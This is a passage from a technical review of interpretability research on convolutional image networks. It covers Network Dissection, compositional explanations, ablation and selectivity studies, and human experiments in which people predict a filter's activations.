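Bau and colleagues also tried a wider layer, which bears on the idea that filters are mixed because there are too few of them. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, which normally follow the convolutional ones, and increased the number of filters in the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. Accuracy on scenes was half a percentage point lower, but the layer matched many more concepts.

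This would be expected if a shortage of channels had forced concepts to share them. But the test is not clean, because the later layers were also removed and more filters give more chances of a match. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 filters, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help it classify scenes. Another possibility is that the additional filters detect things that Broden does not label.

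Differences in width also complicate comparisons between networks. Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG came first when they divided by the number of filters in the layer. The raw count shows how many concepts a layer covers, but the ratio is more relevant to someone inspecting a filter at random.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, although accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. It cannot determine the number of detectors by itself, because ResNets also use it and had the most detectors.

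### What a single label leaves out

A filter can only match a concept that Broden contains. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this, and their examples show that the procedure assigns the nearest available label. It labelled one filter "chequered" when people had described it as detecting windows, and another "crosswalk" when people had written "horizontal lines". A filter with a clear meaning outside the vocabulary would count as uninterpretable.

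Broden's broad labels can also make a mixed filter appear to have one meaning. A filter that responds to the heads and legs of cats, the standard example of Zhang and colleagues, could score well on "cat", since both parts carry that label. Merging the labels also removed words such as "left", so the procedure cannot distinguish a filter for left eyes from one for both eyes.

Keeping only the best label for each filter can also hide unrelated meanings. The published examples of strong detectors include a GoogLeNet filter that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white ellipsoids. Both are in the same layer as the cat-and-car filter 4e:55, but in a copy of the network trained on scenes. The meanings in each pair may be related, since horses and dogs are both animals and a jet may look like a white ellipsoid, but a reader who saw only the label wouldn't know there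 was a second meaning to consider.

The 0.5% threshold discards nearly all of a filter's activations, as Zhang and colleagues objected. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) took the best single filter for dogs and the best one for trains, and calculated the IoU separately for each image that contained the object. The IoU was exactly zero in many images, often because no activation reached the threshold, so even the best dog filter in a layer can fail to respond strongly to many dogs.

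### Concepts spread over several filters

Fong and Vedaldi then measured how much better a combination of filters does than the best single one. For each of 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels, they trained one weight per filter in a layer of AlexNet and predicted where the concept was:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

The bracket is 1 where the activation $A_k$ of filter *k* is above its 0.5% threshold $T_k$, and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and values above one half count as the concept. In a second test, on 1,189 concepts, the combination was used only to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on images not used in training.

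| AlexNet layer | Locating the concept | Telling whether it is present |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A combination of filters should beat a single filter for most concepts, since a single filter is just a combination with one non-zero weight. The concepts for which a single filter did better usually had few training images or covered a very small area. The size of the gain is more informative than how often combinations did better. For networks trained on labelled images, combinations located concepts two to four times as well as single filters on average. In the last layer of AlexNet, performance peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

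The test of location covers only images that contain the concept, so a combination for "dog" is not penalized for marking cats in photographs without dogs. The test of presence also includes images without the concept, and combinations did better on that test too.

Even if it takes 16 filters to locate dogs well, none of them has to be polysemantic, because each could respond to dogs in a different pose or to a different part of the dog. The single filters that match a concept best also tend to get large weights in the combination. In the last layer, this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of the concepts. Net2Vec therefore mainly shows that one filter seldom covers a whole concept, rather than that one filter covers several concepts.

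For the second claim, Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts had the same best filter. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts in the location test. But every concept gets a best filter, however poor the match, so with 682 concepts and 64 filters, each filter was the best match for 10.7 concepts on average. A filter that matches several concepts can also have one meaning. Filter 66 in the last layer was active on sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as a detector for animal torsos.

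### Descriptions with "and", "or" and "not"

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still labelled each filter individually but allowed more flexible labels. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, which has 512 filters, and used the same 0.5% threshold and IoU score. Their procedure combines concepts from a set of 1,105 into a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", rather than choosing just one. It begins with single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step.

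Network Dissection would label filter 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten concepts raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but excludes football fields. The filter evidently responds to sports grounds in general, which the dataset has no single label for.

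The layer's mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise was inevitable, because the search could keep a shorter formula whenever a longer one did not help. Even the longer formulas leave most of the two areas unmatched. The search can also miss the best formula, since it keeps only ten candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces this search with a method that always finds the best formula.

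A formula with "or" in it can describe either a mixed filter or a clean one. One filter's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like three unrelated things, but the images showed that the filter detects vertical rails, which had no label. Someone still had to look at the images to tell whether a filter was mixed or clean.

Like the single labels before them, these formulas describe only a filter's strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method by dividing a filter's activations into several ranges and searching for a formula for each. In principle this could reveal a filter that responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another.

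### How many filters are mixed

Mu and Andreas give the most direct estimate. They inspected 128 filters, chosen at random from 512, together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Sampling error could shift these percentages by about seven points either way.

Judging the filters differently could change the 31% share much more. Of the 88 meaningful filters, 28 were like the one for vertical rails, with a common visual pattern but no obvious connection between the words. Someone who judged by the words alone would have called these mixed as well, raising the share to 53%. The 31% would also be too low if some filters have a second meaning that appears only below the threshold. And if Mu and Andreas recorded the maps after a skip connection, the connection may have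 caused some of the mixing.

As a rough comparison, the raters who checked Network Dissection's labels agreed on an interpretation for 194 of the 256 filters (76%) in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. The other 24% may not all be polysemantic, since a filter can be hard to describe for other reasons. Both figures come from strong activations in networks trained on scenes, where Bau and colleagues found more detectors than in networks trained on ImageNet. On this evidence, mixed filters are common in the last layer, but Zhang's "usually" is too strong unless one also counts weak activations.

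Gupta and Kumar tried to replace such judgements with a calculation, the 2025 polysemanticity index behind their comparison of ResNet-50 layers. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical space, to sort a filter's top patches into two to five groups. The index is a product of three scores:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

*S* measures how well separated the groups are, and *Q* how closely they follow the class labels of the photographs. *D* measures how much better the best text description fits each group than the second-best one. The hats stand for null calibration, a comparison with chance. Gupta and Kumar recalculate each score 20 times on data that should contain no structure, such as patches shuffled between groups. They then rescale the real score so that 0.5 means no better than chance and values near 1 mean far better. A filter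 at chance level on all three scores 0.5³, or 0.125.

Gupta and Kumar do not set an index value above which a filter counts as polysemantic, so the index gives no percentage to compare with the 31%. A high score also does not necessarily mean that a filter responds to unrelated concepts. One reason is the faulty baseline for *S*. Another is that the formula for *D* checks each group's description separately, without comparing the groups. If a dog filter's patches formed two groups, both best described as "dog", *D* could still be high. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much the groups differ from each other.

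Gupta and Kumar also checked whether the groups affect the filter directly. For ten high-scoring filters, they replaced the most active patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the filter's typical range. A patch from the filter's other group lowered the activation significantly, although it should have stayed close to its original level if the filter responds strongly to both groups.

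The ranking of filters is unstable too, so a filter near the top under one choice of settings could easily be in the middle under another. With 40 patches per filter instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. When Gupta and Kumar changed the part of CLIP that processes the text descriptions, the old and new *D* scores had a correlation of 0.21.

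## Removing filters to see whether the clear ones matter

A filter can match a concept well and still make little difference to the network's answers. Researchers test this by ablation, which means fixing a filter's output at a constant value, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and measuring how much worse the answers become. The constant is usually zero, but it can also be the filter's mean activation, which removes the differences between images but keeps the level that later layers usually receive.

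The choice of constant can change the result. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared zero with the mean activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Zero did significantly less damage, perhaps because ReLU already sets many activations to zero, and they used it in the rest of their work.

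### Selective filters and overall accuracy

To compare clear filters with others, Morcos and colleagues adapted a measure from neuroscience, the class selectivity index. They averaged a filter's activations over all positions of its feature map, and then over all test images of each class. If *a* is the mean for the class that activates the filter most and *b* is the mean for all other classes, the index is

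$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

Mean activations of 3 and 1 give a score of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. A filter equally active on every class scores 0, and one active on only a single class scores 1.

They then removed units one at a time from three networks: a small non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each unit, they compared the selectivity index with the damage its removal did to performance on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, where 1 would mean that removing a more selective unit always did more damage. For many highly selective units, removal had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective a filter was, the less damage its removal tended to do. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters was no more harmful than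 removing others.

Depth explains part of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance. Filters in early layers are less selective, and removing them does more damage, which would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within a layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

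Two other findings led Morcos and colleagues to suspect that selectivity might even be harmful. Batch normalisation made filters less selective and networks more robust to the removal of filters. They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the image that activates a unit most, may be a misleading way to understand a network.

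### Damage that the average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured each class separately. One filter in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

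For more than half of the filters in that layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points. Some drop is expected when picking the worst of 365 classes, each with 200 test images, so that 10 points is only 20 images. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions. They rotated the channels, set one rotated channel to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single filters. Single filters are therefore more specialised than arbitrary directions, and the class-level damage is not just an effect of picking the worst class.

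Removing a more selective filter did less damage overall but hurt the worst-hit class more. A good match with a labelled concept also predicted damage to one class, but less strongly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that filters that match concepts contribute to many classes, as a bed detector would. They also trained a predictor on three networks and tested on two others whether it could identify the class that each removal would hurt most. It was right for 38.67% of filters using concept scores and 38.08% using class selectivity, a difference of three filters out of 512. Both results are far better than guessing at random among 365 classes.

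Training can change how much any single filter matters. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the filters in the last convolutional layer at each step. Removing any one filter then caused a smaller loss in accuracy on the class it affected most. Far fewer filters matched a concept, and the network's overall accuracy was 2% lower.

### Training with more or less selectivity

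Ablation can only show what happens when a filter disappears from a network that was trained with it. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective filters in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding the index to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$ is the selectivity index averaged first over the filters in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts at each setting.

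In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity about twentyfold while losing about 2% in accuracy.

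When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity, accuracy dropped even at the smallest value of α they tried, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%. The results were similar when they applied the extra term only to the last three layers, so the harm does not come only from making early filters favour one class when edges help identify every class. This matters for methods that deliberately tie high-layer filters to classes, since those methods also increase selectivity.

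A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single filters into combinations of filters. To check, Leavitt and Morcos calculated how selective the best weighted combination of filter outputs could be. This upper limit fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not merely moved selectivity into combinations. But the limit hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so class information may have survived there in combinations. Zhang's complaint about mixed filters concerns the highest layers.

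### Removing the filters for one scene

Bau and colleagues (2020) removed sets of filters from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. They first removed each of the layer's 512 filters separately and ranked them by how much each removal lowered accuracy on one class in the training images. They then removed the top-ranked filters together and measured the drop in accuracy on different images, so that chance effects in the ranking would not inflate the result.

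For ski resorts, the four most important filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for the top 20.

| Filters left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
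| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important filters reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. A small group of filters therefore accounts for most of the layer's contribution to recognising any one scene.

The ski resort filters were chosen for their importance and only then labelled, so the experiment shows that important filters can be readable. Bau and colleagues instead started from the labels, using a generative model trained on pictures of churches. They removed the 20 filters that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Removing the filters therefore had the effect expected from their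 labels. However, nearly half of the tree area remained, so other filters must produce trees too, and a generative model may use its filters differently from a classifier.

### Readable filters and important filters

The ablation results suggest that a filter can be readable without being important. Morcos and colleagues could remove some selective units with almost no effect, possibly because of redundancy. If two filters detect beds, for example, removing either one may change little. Removing unselective filters often did as much damage as removing selective ones, so filters without a clear meaning can also be important.

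Someone who wants filters with one meaning can reply that class selectivity is the wrong measure of readability. A calculation with CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, supports this. Suppose a filter has a mean activation of 3 on each class it responds to and 0 on the others.

| Filter responds to | Classes | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cats and cars | 2 | 0.80 |
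| Legs of any animal | 6 | 0.29 |

The filter for legs has one clear meaning but scores far below the filter that mixes cats with cars. With more classes, the index becomes even less sensitive to a second meaning. A filter that is equally active on only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores 0.998.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features other than classes. The title of Facebook AI's 2020 post on the work of Leavitt and Morcos, *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks*, obscures this distinction by using "easy-to-interpret" to mean class-selective. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments do not show that a filter for one object part is harmful. A penalty on class selectivity could even favour such filters, because many classes share the same parts. Leavitt and Morcos also mention a 2018 study by Ukita in which filters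 selective for edge orientation *were* more important than others.

Zhou and colleagues still found, however, that removing filters that better matched a labelled concept, such as an object part, did less damage to overall accuracy. Bau and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in VGG-16. Filters that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than filters that ranked that high for one class or none.

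The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. Overall accuracy can stay almost level when one class loses and another gains, and a filter can rank in the top four for a class even if removing it barely lowers that class's accuracy. Both results also rely on each filter's best-matching label, though a filter may have a second meaning. None of these experiments compares filters that respond to a single part with filters that respond to several, so they don't show whether single-part filters matter more.

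### What a removal can show

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between causal relevance and causal role. Ablation can show that the network's output depends on a filter, but several accounts of what the filter does may explain the same damage. Removing the bed filter hurts bedroom recognition, but removing a pillow filter might too. To decide between accounts, Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what each one predicts, including what should *not* change.

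The list of damaged classes can mislead in the same way. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues removed a filter that responds to trade signs on a white background. The most damaged classes were ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Writing on a white surface could explain all three, even though the classes seem unrelated.

Some of the damage may also have little to do with what the removed part computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studies whole blocks, which are groups of operations, in an image classifier that combines transformer attention with a design called Mamba. It compares the damage from replacing a block's output with its mean to the damage from a control, which makes a change of the same size in the same place but shuffles it among the channels. In the smallest model, the average difference in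 damage was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a pure transformer, mean replacement did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control.

Such a control would help with filters too. The random directions that Zhou and colleagues removed served a similar purpose, but they did not match the size of each filter's output. Removing a block from the smallest MambaVision also lowered the score by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little damage to explain.

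Removing one part at a time can miss what several parts do together. Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model, where switching off a single readable unit barely changed the predictions. The paper attributes this to copies of the same feature in many units and recommends removing a direction instead, which removes the feature from all those units at once.

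The advantage of removing directions rather than single units seems to depend on the activation function. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on two separate tasks. It scored how well one removal could impair only the first task and another only the second. In networks with the tanh function, which lets activations be negative, removing single units scored 0, while removing directions scored 0.37 or 0.47 depending on the method. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, even removing single units could separate the tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that ReLU ties concepts to single channels, although these networks are not convolutional.

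Groups of selective units in vision models also seem to matter more than the 2018 results for single units suggest. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024), Prince, Alvarez and Konkle switched off units selective for faces, scenes and other categories in networks trained without class labels. Removing each group impaired recognition in a different way. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition in a model that arranges its units on a sheet, as in the brain.

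In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) still made good predictions of human brain activity after removing a network's category-selective units. Hu and colleagues cite this as further evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but it does not show that a network can recognise faces equally well without its face-selective units.

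## Testing whether people can predict a filter's response

Someone who understands what a filter detects should be able to predict how strongly it will respond to an image they haven't seen. Testing these predictions doesn't require a list of labelled concepts, because participants never have to name anything. It is also a better measure of human understanding than removing the filter, which can worsen the network's answers whether or not anyone knows what the filter detects.

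### Choosing between two photographs

Most later work follows the experiment that Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it very weakly. The channel's activation is averaged over its whole feature map. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and the participant picks the one that activates the channel more. A participant who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

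The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made by feature visualisation. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 91% correct for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better than the synthetic images.

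Photographs may have an unfair advantage, because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that testing with photographs is right because people want explanations of how a network treats natural images.

Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay participants. Participants were only slightly more accurate on channels that earlier researchers had chosen as especially readable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. This gives some reassurance that the hand-picked pictures in publications are representative, although ten participants are too few to rule out a modest difference. The number of reference images mattered more. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

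The easy channels seemed to show clear object parts or shapes, while the reference images for the hard ones often varied widely. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not tell how they had done it.

### What synthetic images add

Photographs rarely show one feature alone. The images that most strongly activate a filter for feathers will include birds, and someone looking at them can't easily tell whether the filter responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this problem by building an image from scratch. It starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels in thousands of small steps to raise the filter's average activation.

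This simple procedure tends to produce noisy patterns, so researchers shift and rotate the image a little between steps and penalise unnatural-looking results. They also reward differences between the images in a batch, so that a polysemantic filter's several concepts all have a chance to appear. If this reward has too much weight, the images no longer activate the filter strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore searched for the largest weight at which the synthetic images still activated each unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

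If synthetic images isolate what causes a filter to activate, they should help people predict how the filter's response changes when part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. Simpler kinds of reference image helped about as much, so the experiment gave no sign that synthetic images offer special insight into causes.

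Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these images the way it processes photographs. Someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misrepresent what a unit does, but the study also covered an ordinary InceptionV1. Each unit in that network's last layer stands for one class. The researchers made a synthetic image for each of these units and compared the activations it produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs. On their similarity scale, 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes.

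The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat image was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas are. This shows that an image can strongly activate the right unit by a route that photographs don't normally take. The check covers only one visualisation method and the final class units, so it doesn't show how far the problem affects filters in the middle of the network.

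Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a filter's activation from the images that activate it most and least can guarantee an error smaller than half the filter's range. Suppose two filters both have their highest activation, 10, on the same picture of a cat's head and their lowest, 0, on the same blank image. On a picture of a car, one gives 9 and the other gives 1. The extreme images don't distinguish the two filters, and a filter's activation on the car could be anywhere from 0 to 10, so the safest prediction is 5, which could be wrong by up to 5.

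This result covers the worst case. Participants in the two-choice experiments did much better than chance with synthetic images, so real filters must behave more regularly than the proof requires. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a filter most strongly, since they too come only from the ends of its activation range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. The synthetic pictures for the cat-and-car filter 4e:55 are therefore better evidence of what can activate it than of what usually does in photographs.

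Newer methods may produce clearer pictures. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small blinded comparison in which four people and two AI models rated the images that three methods had made for 100 features. All the raters gave the new method, EnergyDPS, the highest scores for showing a clear shared concept. But they didn't predict any activations, so the comparison doesn't show that the clearer images are more accurate.

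### Larger networks are no easier to predict

A larger network might have enough units to give each feature its own, which would make single units easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this by repeating the two-choice experiment on nine image models. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions.

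More than 1,900 people took part online and gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed the attention and quality checks, leaving 30 for most units. With photographs as references, participants' accuracy was around 80% for every model. No model was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder, although the models' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both.

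Units within one model differed much more than the models did. To explain this, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the feature maps. They expected units whose activation had one clear peak to be easier to understand than units whose activation was spread across the map, but they found no reliable relationship. This suggests that the scattered activation behind Zhang's complaint about chaotic maps is a poor guide to whether people can predict a filter's overall response. However, some of the units came from the outputs of skip-connection blocks, where a map already combines several filters.

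### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph *q* and a set of reference images *E*. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

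$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where + marks strongly activating images, − marks weakly activating ones, σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets how confident the choices are. If the strongly activating photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two reference sets, and the other photograph has 0.4 and 0.5, the bracket is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.4. It is positive, so *p* is above one half. The score for a unit is the average over 20 such choices.

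Across the units that people had already judged, the automatic and human scores correlated at 0.80. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect automatic score to a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used the automatic score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 participants, the easy units scored higher than randomly chosen ones, and the hard units scored lower.

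The automatic score let researchers compare more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. Most of the difference between models came from a tail of units that were hard to predict. In the models with the most varied units, these formed a separate group that scored only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. A model's average can therefore describe its typical unit poorly, and two models whose best units are equally predictable may differ only in how many units people can barely predict.

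More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within a network, scores generally rose with depth after an early dip, then fell in the last tenth of the layers. So higher layers are not always harder to predict, even though Zhang found their filters the most mixed. Convolutional and linear layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network also scored higher. That fits the idea that extra channels reduce superposition, but other differences between layers, such as depth, could also explain it.

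DreamSim succeeds without examining how the network computes its activations, because photographs that strongly activate a unit often look alike. Participants could succeed in the same way. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. A high score shows that the images that most strongly activate a unit have something visible in common, but not why the unit responds to them.

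### Correct choices that do not need one meaning

A mixed filter can also score well. Suppose half of the photographs that activate a filter most strongly show cats and half show cars. If the new photograph shows a cat, the participant only has to find a cat among the nine strong reference images. If the nine were chosen at random, the chance that none of them shows a cat is 1 in 512. The two-choice test therefore measures how predictable a filter's strongest responses are, and a high score doesn't show that the filter is monosemantic.

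Participants can succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should reveal little about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, probably because one of the two photographs resembled the weakly activating images.

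In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores and conclude that the transformer is more interpretable, because it scored roughly 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 scored 23 above its own. But the ResNet-50 also had less room above its baseline. It gained 23 of 40 possible points, or 58%, and the transformer gained 26.4 of 46.4, or 57%, so the two are practically equal on that calculation.

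The standard test also ignores where in the image a filter responds, because it averages the activations across the feature map. On a map with 49 positions, a single activation of 49 with zeros elsewhere has the same average as an activation of 1 at every position. A participant could therefore predict the average correctly without knowing which part of the photograph caused the response.

### The middle of a filter's range

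The original test uses a very small part of a filter's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew the strongly activating images for each unit from its top 200 in the ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million photographs. They then made the task harder for two models, a ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned images. They kept the reference images equally extreme but took the photographs to choose between from less extreme points of the unit's range. About 12,800 photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does.

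Even this small change sharply lowered accuracy when the references were photographs, and brought it close to chance when they were synthetic images. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not always stay easy, so the original score can't identify the units that people understand over a wider range of responses.

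The harder test might be unfair if a unit behaves one way for a few extreme images and another way for the rest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for a separate peak of very high activations, but the activations tapered off smoothly. They take this as a sign that both sets of images reflect the same behaviour. However, a mixed filter can also produce a smooth curve. If it responds strongly to cats' heads and moderately to their legs, the two groups of activations can overlap, and participants who had seen only heads would fail when tested on legs.

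### Vision foundation models in 2026

Colin and colleagues then tested four foundation models, which learn from very large image collections and serve as the basis for many tasks. They compared these with two supervised models, which learn from labelled classes. All six are vision transformers, so the results do not apply directly to convolutional filters.

They tested the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. They chose these over raw units because the amount of mixing in single units differs between models, so a comparison of units could partly measure superposition. However, each result then depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, and the choice assumes that the features are cleaner than the units. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their automatic score to such features,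 they found little gain in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, but an increase from 0.85 to as much as 0.92 in a ResNet-50 layer.

To choose features that matter to each model, Colin and colleagues took 559 images and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's answer on each. Participants saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps marking where it was active. They then did one of two tasks:

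- *Clicking.* They clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a point with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active point scores 100.
- *Describing.* They wrote a short description of the feature. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well it fitted the feature's strongest image regions, where 0.19 is chance, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were.

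The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table shows the median for each model.

| Model | Type | Clicking | Fit of description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
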